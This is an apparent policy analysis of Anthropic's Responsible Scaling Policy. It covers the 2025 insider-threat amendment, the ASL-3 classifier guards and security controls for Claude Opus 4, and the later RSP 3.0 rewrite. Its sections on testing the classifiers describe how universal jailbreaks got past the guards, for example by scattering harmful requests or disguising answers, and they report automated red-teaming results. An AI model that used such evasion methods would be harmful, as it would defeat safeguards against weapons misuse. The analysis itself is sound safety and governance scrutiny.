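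The overlap is still incomplete, because a gang with a willing employee's password may lack her security key, her knowledge of which requests look normal and her ability to talk a colleague into approving one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published at the launch of Opus 4, lists two-party authorisation among the new security measures. Anthropic had therefore built at least one control that could restrain the people it had just excluded, though after 14 May it could have removed that control without breaking its promise on insiders.

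The amendment may also have removed an informal check on the company's security. Greenblatt pointed out that one of the easiest ways for technically skilled employees to judge security is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves. An engineer who found an easy route previously had grounds to question whether the company met its standard, but after the amendment a manager could reply that the standard did not cover theft by that engineer.

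### Did Anthropic comply throughout May?

More seriously, the timing made Greenblatt worry that Anthropic had been out of compliance before it changed the footnote. If its security already met the old standard, the company had little obvious reason to make the change a week before launch.

Whether Anthropic breached its policy depends on when ASL-3 began to apply to Opus 4. RSP 2.1 required ASL-3 safeguards, or equivalent interim measures, once Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold. The rule covered storing a model as well as deploying it, so Anthropic could have breached it before any customer used Opus 4.

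Anthropic says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. Opus 4 then clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, but did not say when it reached that conclusion.

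| Date in 2025 | What happened | What had to be true for Anthropic to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | RSP 2.1 took effect with the old footnote | Each stored model was far enough below the thresholds for ASL-2, or had ASL-3 safeguards |
| Unpublished | Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4 | If this was before 14 May, the weights promptly received security that dealt with most insider risk, or equivalent interim measures |
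| 14 May | RSP 2.2 took effect | If Anthropic had already reached its conclusion, the weights had security that met the new, narrower standard |
| 22 May | Anthropic released Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 | The model met the deployment standard and the narrower security standard, and did not need ASL-4 |

These dates fit several possible sequences of events. Anthropic might have reached its conclusion in April, for example, when its security already satisfied the old footnote. In that case it complied throughout, and it may have changed the wording because the stricter controls were too burdensome to maintain. Or it might have found its security inadequate and used interim measures until the amendment took effect, which the rules also allowed.

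A third possibility is that Anthropic reached its conclusion on or after 14 May, in which case the old footnote never applied to Opus 4. That would have left at most eight days between the decision and the launch. The policy allowed this, although it recommended finishing the tests and the decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one fully tested. Greenblatt thought it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its evaluations until it had lowered the requirement, but no public evidence shows that it did.

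Anthropic might also have believed that the old footnote never covered people with access. The changelog for RSP 2.2 is consistent with this, since Anthropic wrote there that it had previously excluded only the narrower group "explicitly". Karnofsky has recalled that some employees thought ASL-3 required no protection against sophisticated insiders. If so, the company could have complied under its own interpretation, even if most outside readers would have disagreed.

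The remaining possibility is a breach, in which Anthropic reached its conclusion before 14 May, its security fell short of the old standard, and it had no adequate interim measures in place. The timing is a reason to ask whether this happened, but doesn't prove that it did. It does suggest that someone at the company compared the footnote with the safeguards about to go live and decided that the footnote's requirements were too strict.

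Two internal records could probably settle the matter: the dated decision on Opus 4's capabilities and any assessment of security against the old footnote. If the company relied on interim measures, there should be a third record, because the policy required its leaders to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### What Anthropic's staff said later

Anthropic employees discussed the amendment in public six months later, during an argument about cloud providers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ASL-3 standard covers theft by corporate espionage teams. Habryka's *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* (2025) argued that such a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could access the machines and extract the weights.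 He put the chance that any of the three would consider this worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent, but Anthropic had made no exception for attackers who were unlikely to try.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that the May amendment dealt with his concerns. Karnofsky also wrote that the amendment put this threat out of scope.

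Their answer works only if "insiders" can include people at other companies, but Anthropic had attached the footnote to the words "internal employees". Karnofsky defended the broader meaning by citing a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka estimated that under that definition there would be 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders, whereas he and the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought that most people the definition covered worked at Anthropic.

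He then said he had understood a sophisticated insider to be someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. He could not explain, "even after asking around", why the footnote referred instead to systems that process the weights. The difference matters for a data-centre technician who can reach a server but is not authorised to read the weights on it. The technician is a sophisticated insider under the published wording, if "insider" includes partners' staff, but not under Karnofsky's reading.

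Habryka replied that his original charge applied again under the narrower reading, because it put many people at the cloud companies back in scope. Another participant answered that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can reach customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had found no gaps in this protection. Habryka was not convinced that the protection would hold against someone with unlimited physical access to the hardware. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic met the standard, although he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

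Karnofsky promised to press for clearer wording in the next version, and by 2026 the security requirement covered insider threats again, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Although Karnofsky worked on the policy, six months after the May 2025 amendment he could not say why the company had drawn the line where it did. Neither he nor Clinton said in the exchange when Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3.

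## Which ASL-3 safeguards were put in place, and did they meet the standard?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied both ASL-3 standards without having determined that the model needed them. It was still testing how much Opus 4 could help with CBRN weapons, and said it might remove or adjust the new protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

Anthropic gave two reasons for not waiting. It wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and it expected to have to improve them through use. The tests also take longer to interpret as a model nears a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was not close enough to the threshold to raise the question of whether it needed these protections.

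Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 precautionary, but its policy required the standard once the company could not rule out that the model needed it. Because the measure was not voluntary, Anthropic could not choose which parts of the standard to adopt, and the safeguards should be judged against all of it.

### The deployment safeguards

The deployment standard requires protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's dangerous abilities. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted copy of an internal assessment, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It set no numerical target because, it argued, nobody could yet measure the underlying risk.

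After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, especially those that anyone could find online and that kept the model's answers detailed and accurate. It did not try to stop users from getting single, commonly available facts.

The main new obstacle was a set of classifier guards, separate models that check inputs and outputs and block a defined class of harmful content. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the guards on them. To change what the guards block, Anthropic can edit the constitution and retrain them.

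At first the guards covered only biological weapons, although the capability threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's launch announcement described the guards as blocking CBRN information, and a footnote in its longer report gave the narrower scope. For the other three types of weapon, Opus 4 had to rely on older protections such as its training to refuse, which users had repeatedly defeated. Anthropic could justify this if biological weapons were by far the most likely danger, but it kept its detailed threat models private.

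Other layers were meant to catch whatever got past the guards. Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. They can no longer block an answer at that point, but they may reveal a jailbreak. A bug bounty pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. Hired investigators search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some biologists, can apply for an exemption from the guards, but Anthropic vets them before granting one.

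When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations and retrain the guards on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although deploying a new guard could take days.

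Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. Someone working on a weapon for 60 days might then have access to a jailbroken model on up to 6 to 12 of those days. The interruptions could ruin the project if they need advice at every stage, but one day is enough if they can ask all their questions at once and work from the answers. Anthropic acknowledged the second possibility but thought it less likely, and provisionally left it out of its main analysis.

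### Testing the classifiers in 2025

Anthropic had been testing this kind of guard for some time. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a prototype that protected an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten dangerous questions. About 183 people actively took part. An automated grader passed an answer if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

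The participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours. None passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report passed on more than five.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version to block chemical weapons content. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent, and it blocked more than 95 per cent of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the unguarded model. But the human attackers who tested the prototype had not tested this version. The study showed that one guard could withstand determined people and that another could be cheap and unobtrusive, but not that a single guard could do both.

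The safeguards did worse in a later public challenge. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, four got past them on all eight, so universal jailbreaks existed. Finding one took skill and time, with each of the four needing at least 33 hours and the average being 50.

Anthropic argued that these jailbreaks also made the model less useful. Successful answers were less detailed on average than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions, but slightly more detailed on the other. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so their scores may understate what they could have extracted.

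Anthropic's most direct evidence came from a trial with 24 people who had scientific training but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight used only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that ran a known jailbreak on it. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, which scored about the same. The jailbreak got the model to answer, but the answers apparently gave these novices little practical help. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade a model's answers as much.

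The public challenge and the earlier study tested different guards from the ones that protected Opus 4. The production guards were smaller and tuned to refuse less often, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to beat. In automated tests, the release candidate blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 disguised biology questions. It also blocked 98.3 per cent of attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1 per cent for the prototype. These are good results against known methods, but a real attacker would look for new ones. Human testers found several more jailbreaks before and around the launch, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them.

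### The classifiers of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two blind spots in the previous generation of guards. Attackers could scatter a dangerous request among harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a guard reading only the answer would not recognise it. US and UK government testers also found universal jailbreaks that used disguise, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and the company improved its filters in response.

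Such attacks usually make a model less capable, but by very different amounts. Opus 4 scored 74 per cent on a set of hard science questions in normal use, 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under another. An attacker who kept looking might find a method that reduced the model's capability even less.

The researchers replaced the old pair of guards with one that reads each answer together with the question. To reduce computation, they added a first check that runs a simple calculation on the main model's internal signals as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, go on to the larger guard. The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is "serious" if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

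| System | Red-teaming attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Guard that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two guards in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty; outside experts found some | 27.8% | 0.036% |
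| Final system, with the internal check | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, which removes a commercial reason to switch the safeguards off. The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If that system were no more robust than the previous generation, the expected number would be about 3.7, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The bounty's questions and rewards also changed between systems, which complicates the comparison. Still, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

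By October 2026, the hours people spent trying to break the safeguards had become a poorer guide to safety. Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons guards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

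Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses before attackers do. But an attacker with a comparable tool would no longer need rare skill or a week of free time, and Anthropic's 2025 case for its safeguards relied heavily on few attackers having either. Anthropic has not yet published how much harmful detail the automated attacks extracted, so the result does not show that the safeguards fail in practice.

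In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons safeguards had not covered a platform where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, according to a summary of the disclosure carried by Webull.

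The safeguards were missing from this platform for eleven months. Jailbreak testing could not have revealed this, because a malicious contractor would not have needed to get past them. Anthropic had planned for this problem in 2025, when it promised to list the places where its models ran and check that each still had its safeguards. It had also written that if its safeguards went down and the model answered harmful questions as a result, it would consider this worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was circulating.

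### The security safeguards

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal its model weights, but excludes certain insiders and state programmes. Anthropic examined six routes to the weights, including infected laptops, tampered software, office break-ins and badly configured cloud systems. It then added more than 100 controls, many of them standard practice at other security-conscious companies.

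One of these is two-party control, the planned system of temporary, approved access to the weights. A thief who takes over one employee's account still has to deceive somebody else. Employees must also use a physical security key. Another control, allowlisting, lets employees' devices run only approved software, which stops much ordinary malware. Anthropic also requires extra review of changes to sensitive code and uses Claude to help check the routine ones.

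One measure, which the company described as "a more unique, experimental control", limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up far more space than the text it sends to users, so a limit can slow the theft of the weights while still letting the text through. If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them out would take about 28 hours at ten megabytes a second and nearly 12 days at one megabyte a second. During that time, security staff could notice the unusual traffic and block it, even if the thief had already broken through the other defences.

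The limits on outbound data were only preliminary at launch. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish the theft before being caught, so they can't have contributed much to meeting the standard on 22 May. They had already been useful, though, because the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems before it could restrict it.

Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security, down from 8 per cent a year earlier. The number of security staff may still have grown with the company, but their share fell by about a third, and stayed just inside the expected range, while Anthropic was preparing for a higher security level.

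Outsiders have much less evidence about the security safeguards than about the deployment safeguards. Independent auditors reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 security controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also hired experts to simulate attacks, but published no results. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, without indicating how many exceptions and bypasses there were. Secrecy is reasonable here, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it means readers can learn which controls exist without learning how well they work together.

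### How much did Anthropic foresee?

In its non-binding plan of October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of deployment protection and 17 areas of security work. Comparing the plan with the measures of May 2025 shows how well the company predicted its own safeguards seven months ahead.

| Safeguard | Plan in October 2024 | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for trusted users | Tiered access after checks on the customer and the intended use | Manual vetting, then exemption from certain guards |
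| Real-time guards | Classifiers for prompts and for answers as the model writes them | In place, for biological weapons only |
| Later review | Cheap models flag conversations for stronger ones to analyse | Stronger classifiers review conversations afterwards |
| Rapid response | Retrain the guards, with changes to the model's instructions as a stopgap | Retrain the guards, often within 1 to 10 days |
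| Access to weights | Security key, stated reason, another employee's approval, temporary access | In place |
| Software on staff devices | Only approved software can run | In place |
| Limits on outgoing data | Absent | Preliminary limits in place |

Anthropic foresaw all four deployment layers and most of the important security controls, partly because the plan described work already under way. The company noted that many of the security measures were in place when it published the list, and it had discussed two-party control publicly as early as July 2023. So it could have kept a short list of minimum measures in the binding policy, including two-party control and real-time guards, with little risk that they would be obsolete by May.

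Egress limits are the main omission from the plan. Anthropic kept the plan general for security reasons, so it may have been considering them privately. If it was not, a list written in October could have missed a control that looked promising by May. That is a good reason not to treat a list as complete, but a weaker reason not to have one, because a policy that sets minimum measures still lets a company add others.

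How well the guards would perform was harder to predict than which tools would be used. The plan contains no figure for how long the guards should withstand an expert or how many harmless requests they may refuse. Three months later, the only version that Sharma and colleagues had tested against people at scale refused 44 per cent of traffic. If Anthropic had set a demanding robustness target in October, it might have chosen one that no usable system could reach.

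Anthropic wrote these measures into its policy after building them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company has committed since February 2026 to keep at least ASL-3 protections, including classifier guards, at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises guards at least as robust as the first ones, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

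### How Anthropic judged its own safeguards

To show that it had met the two standards, Anthropic published tables that matched each criterion with the relevant measures. For example, they list the technique for retraining the guards beside "rapid remediation". The tables show that the company took measures to address every criterion, but not that those measures were sufficient.

Anthropic also published an argument that its deployment safeguards met the standard, but no comparable argument for security. It considered seven ways someone might get sustained help from the model: using a public jailbreak, finding a private one, buying a private one, exploiting a trusted customer's exemption, stealing the weights, using a copy someone else had stolen, or asking questions that looked innocent. Anthropic believed that its safeguards greatly reduced the risk from public jailbreaks and made the other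 six unlikely.

Whether the safeguards met the deployment standard depended largely on how strictly Anthropic read it. Anthropic acknowledged that other readings were possible and rejected two very strict ones, which would have required it to block every conceivable path to harm or make its safeguards 100 per cent effective. Few people would insist on either. A more moderate reading might have required guards against chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and Anthropic did not explain why the standard didn't require them. It also published its interpretation in the same document as its conclusion that it had met the standard, so outsiders had no chance to question the interpretation first.

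On that interpretation, Anthropic probably met the deployment standard for biological weapons. Before the guards were added, almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak posted online. Afterwards, experts needed tens of hours to find one, and the novices covered by the threshold would have found it harder. The case is much weaker for the other three kinds of weapon, because the company offered little evidence that Opus 4's older protections were robust.

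The final decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary from October 2024, proposed strong third-party audits as a better check. An auditor could have seen the internal evidence Anthropic withheld, including details of its threat models.

### Weights on other companies' computers

Settling the dispute over cloud providers depends on that private evidence. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop Amazon, Google or Microsoft from taking the weights from their own data centres, while Clinton said the ASL-3 protections applied there too.

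Anthropic had listed the controls its partners must have, including multi-party code review, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insider threats. These would hinder a rogue technician, but they are less reassuring against the attack Habryka described, in which the technician's employer wants the theft to succeed and controls the cameras and access logs. Habryka also pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to protect a model from people with physical access to the machines. Most of those measures were not yet standard practice, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's partners had not fully adopted them.

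Karnofsky read "sophisticated insider" more narrowly, which kept most of the cloud companies' staff within the standard's scope. In the comments under Habryka's post, he guessed that these staff would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but was "not personally confident of that".

He also doubted that the threat mattered much at this level of capability. His main concern was terrorists, and Amazon's executives are unlikely to pass a stolen model to them. Habryka largely agreed about the danger. He did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless, and he had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious. But he objected that the company had promised protection against corporate espionage teams without excepting the three best placed to steal from it. He suggested that Anthropic either add an exception for its cloud providers or define "insider" properly.

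The standard already required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria on partners' systems. That document could show whether the company had considered a hostile cloud provider and, if so, what would stop one. But Anthropic has published only a summary of the controls, and Clinton said he could not discuss specific partners.

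## What became of the safeguards promised for more capable models?

Anthropic never wrote the ASL-4 standard. In 2023 it promised to define that tier by the time its models reached ASL-3, but when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, ASL-4 consisted of two capability thresholds and a short phrase about security. Nine months later the company stopped defining higher tiers and moved most of what those tiers might have required into recommendations for the whole industry.

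### Two promises about ASL-4

RSP 1.0 contained only a sketch of ASL-4, with a deadline for finishing it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Anthropic released Opus 4, quotes the company's general promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic also made a more specific promise to define the ASL-4 capability thresholds and a set of "warning sign evaluations" before training an ASL-3 model. These evaluations were tests meant to show that a model was getting close to the thresholds.

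The narrower promise covered only thresholds and evaluations, which determine when safeguards are required. Anthropic could therefore have kept it in full without deciding how to protect an ASL-4 model. The general promise also covered safeguards, but it did not specify how detailed their definition had to be.

Both promises gave staff time to prepare. If Anthropic had defined ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, its engineers could have spent the whole ASL-3 period working to meet the ASL-4 standard.

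Anthropic withdrew the promise about evaluations on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it activated ASL-3. The company explained in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) that the rule would add "unnecessary complexity", because capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. For example, a model might automate AI research long before it could help a state design new weapons. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

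This is a good reason not to group the tests by level, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should write them later. The company could have promised to define the tests for each threshold once a model reached the threshold below it in the same field.

RSP 2.1 set a much later deadline for describing safeguards than the 2023 promise had. Anthropic would describe them as soon as feasible, and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. A description finished the day before training began would have met this deadline.

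RSP 2.1 tied two capability thresholds to ASL-4 safeguards. One was CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic expected this threshold to require both the deployment and security standards for ASL-4, which it planned to set out in "a future update". The other was AI R&D-5, the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically. This threshold required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described in a parenthesis as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. The ASL-3 standards were more detailed, with eleven criteria between them.

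### Obsolete's criticism and Anthropic's reply

Obsolete argued that Anthropic had broken one of its earliest promises by releasing a model under ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The spokesperson said the October 2024 rewrite had made ASLs sets of increasingly strict safety measures and no longer required the company to define future ones in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

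These two replies conflict. If ASL-4 is a set of safety measures, describing the models that would need it does not define it, because the measures are still missing. The appeal to October 2024 is also incomplete, since Anthropic's own changelog records that the rule on evaluations ended in March 2025.

The charge that Anthropic acted quietly is partly fair. The company disclosed its decision in the changelog at the back of the policy, but in its website summary of the same update, it mentioned only the new promise to reconsider thresholds, not the promise it replaced. Obsolete later amended its article to acknowledge that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change.

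The gap hindered preparation, because a security team cannot work towards a standard that nobody has written, and outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was on course to meet it. It did not make Opus 4 itself more dangerous. Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4, which it could do by comparing the model with the thresholds.

### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

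The promised update came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the higher tiers instead of defining them. Anthropic now uses "ASL" only for protections already in place. For more capable models, Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on the tests that would show a model had passed a threshold, or on the mitigations the model would then need. Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, much as in a safety case.

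In an appendix on ASLs, Anthropic explains that a specific list of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It prefers to describe what kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover. But ASL-4 never had a list of controls. ASL-3 had a partial one in 2023, and Anthropic removed most of it before any model needed it. Anthropic could have written ASL-4 the way it rewrote ASL-3 in 2024, by naming the attackers without prescribing the measures.

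RSP 3.0 names attackers for the higher thresholds. But Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for every frontier developer. It will campaign for the recommendations and use them to guide its own work, but it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them.

The table shows both for the highest threshold, which a model reaches when it can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

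| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Show that theft will not make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This probably means security close to RAND's SL4 |
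| Misuse by users | Become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined | Show that even well-resourced teams are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
| Malicious insiders | Keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour | Show that even insiders with the most access will get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
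| Dangerous goals in the model itself | Assess its models' behaviour and tendencies systematically | Show that nobody has trained such goals into the model, deliberately or by accident, or that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe for other reasons |

RSP 2.1 required Anthropic to have security against theft by states before it could go ahead with a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. RSP 3.0 made that security a recommendation and required the company only to research the problem. Anthropic's plans mostly describe projects rather than the results it recommends, so it could complete every project and still lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service.

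The unusually strict recommendation on insiders calls for controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as the most privileged technical staff. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded from ASL-3's scope anyone who could even request access to the systems that process the weights. The policy now addresses insiders again, but the strict controls are only a recommendation, and for models far more capable than Opus 4. Anthropic itself plans to monitor insiders.

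The safeguards for the higher of the two weapons thresholds changed in a similar way. Anthropic had expected to need both ASL-4 standards for models that could help expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons. It now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and give governments its ideas for detecting them early. Security close to SL4 appears only in the recommendations.

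At the lower weapons threshold, which covers help for people with basic technical training, Anthropic promises more than it asks of other developers. It will maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections, but it recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic" theft of model weights. RSP 2.1 used the same word for the attackers that the weaker ASL-2 standard should stop. Developers might need to do more than this, because stealing a model must still not make small teams more likely to cause a catastrophe. RSP 3.0 also drops radiological and nuclear weapons from both weapons thresholds.

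### Could one company reach the highest levels alone?

Anthropic justified the split by arguing that one company might not be able to put the strongest safeguards in place alone. In its announcement of the new policy, it cited RAND's view that SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

This supports a narrower claim than the one Anthropic made. Anthropic's recommendations for the most capable models call for security close to SL4, where the attacker RAND had in mind has about a hundredth of the SL5 attacker's budget. RAND's experts disagreed about what it would take to reach SL4, but Anthropic presented no evidence that a single company could not do it. The help that RAND thought necessary for SL5 would come from a government, which could give it to one company without involving its rivals.

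In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in RSP 2.1 that its required safeguards, which included security against state theft at AI R&D-5, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By February 2026, it thought the stronger protections "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement what it had learned about SL4 in between.

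A better argument is that stronger security at one company does much less good if its competitors don't match it. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a hostile state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing each model in a given year. If the attempts are independent, the state has about an 88 per cent chance of stealing at least one. If one company cuts its risk to 5 per cent, at great expense, the state's chance falls only to 76 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to 14 per cent.

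But the example assumes the models are equally capable. If one company's model is far ahead, the state cannot get the same abilities elsewhere, so protecting that model is valuable even if no other company protects its own. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in part, since it separately promises to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead.

The recommended level of security also depends on cooperation between states. States that join a credible safety regime would not have to guard their models' weights against one another, so developers could aim to defend against the strongest state outside it. If enough states joined, the standard would be easier to meet.

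The argument is weakest for controls on insiders, such as stopping a company's chief executive from using a model without restrictions. These controls might slow the company's research, but whether they work doesn't depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic also fears that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It acknowledged in RSP 3.0 that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it withdrew its unconditional promises because of a forecast. In November 2026, however, the company chose on its own to put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This shows that one developer can pause briefly without the others, though reaching SL4 might take far longer.

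### Is a strong argument a safeguard?

Critics of RSP 3.0 objected that Anthropic would judge its own arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "They decide what is a good argument," and concluded that the company had almost no meaningful commitments left on model releases. He had some sympathy with the view that nobody yet knows where all the red lines should be, but he thought it was a bad sign if a company could not name any.

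Mowshowitz's conclusion is close to correct for the higher thresholds. According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. Under RSP 3.0, it must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. But his criticism goes too far for the lower weapons threshold, because Anthropic still promises to keep classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones.

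Anthropic anticipated part of Mowshowitz's objection, writing in the policy that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good mitigation, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. That would answer him if a third party had this power over all frontier developers. None does yet, so how strict the requirement for a strong argument is depends on who judges the argument.

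Karnofsky bases his defence of the new policy on the warning that staff may comply only on paper with a requirement they find unreasonable. An ASL-4 standard that required protection against states would have been much harder to meet than ASL-3, and staff might have looked for a convenient interpretation instead of trying to meet it.

Anthropic similarly wrote in the announcement that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. When a company openly drops a requirement, its critics can at least see what it dropped. RSP 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports, which assess its models' dangers and describe any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations.

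Still, Anthropic had options between an impossible standard and an easy one. It could have kept binding requirements for what a single company can do, such as controls on insiders, and turned the rest into recommendations. Karnofsky's argument is a reason to make requirements realistic, and it would have supported either a more modest ASL-4 or the decision to have none.

The timing also gave critics some grounds for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4. That threshold required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, but the next research threshold required ASL-4. Anthropic was open about acting early, writing that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

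### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic updated the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version on the company's website on 2 December.

None of the four updates changed the safeguards that Anthropic plans or recommends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes since its previous edition, which concern two thresholds and how the company prepares, redacts and reviews the reports. The safeguards stayed the same partly because requirements as general as a "strong argument" rarely go out of date.

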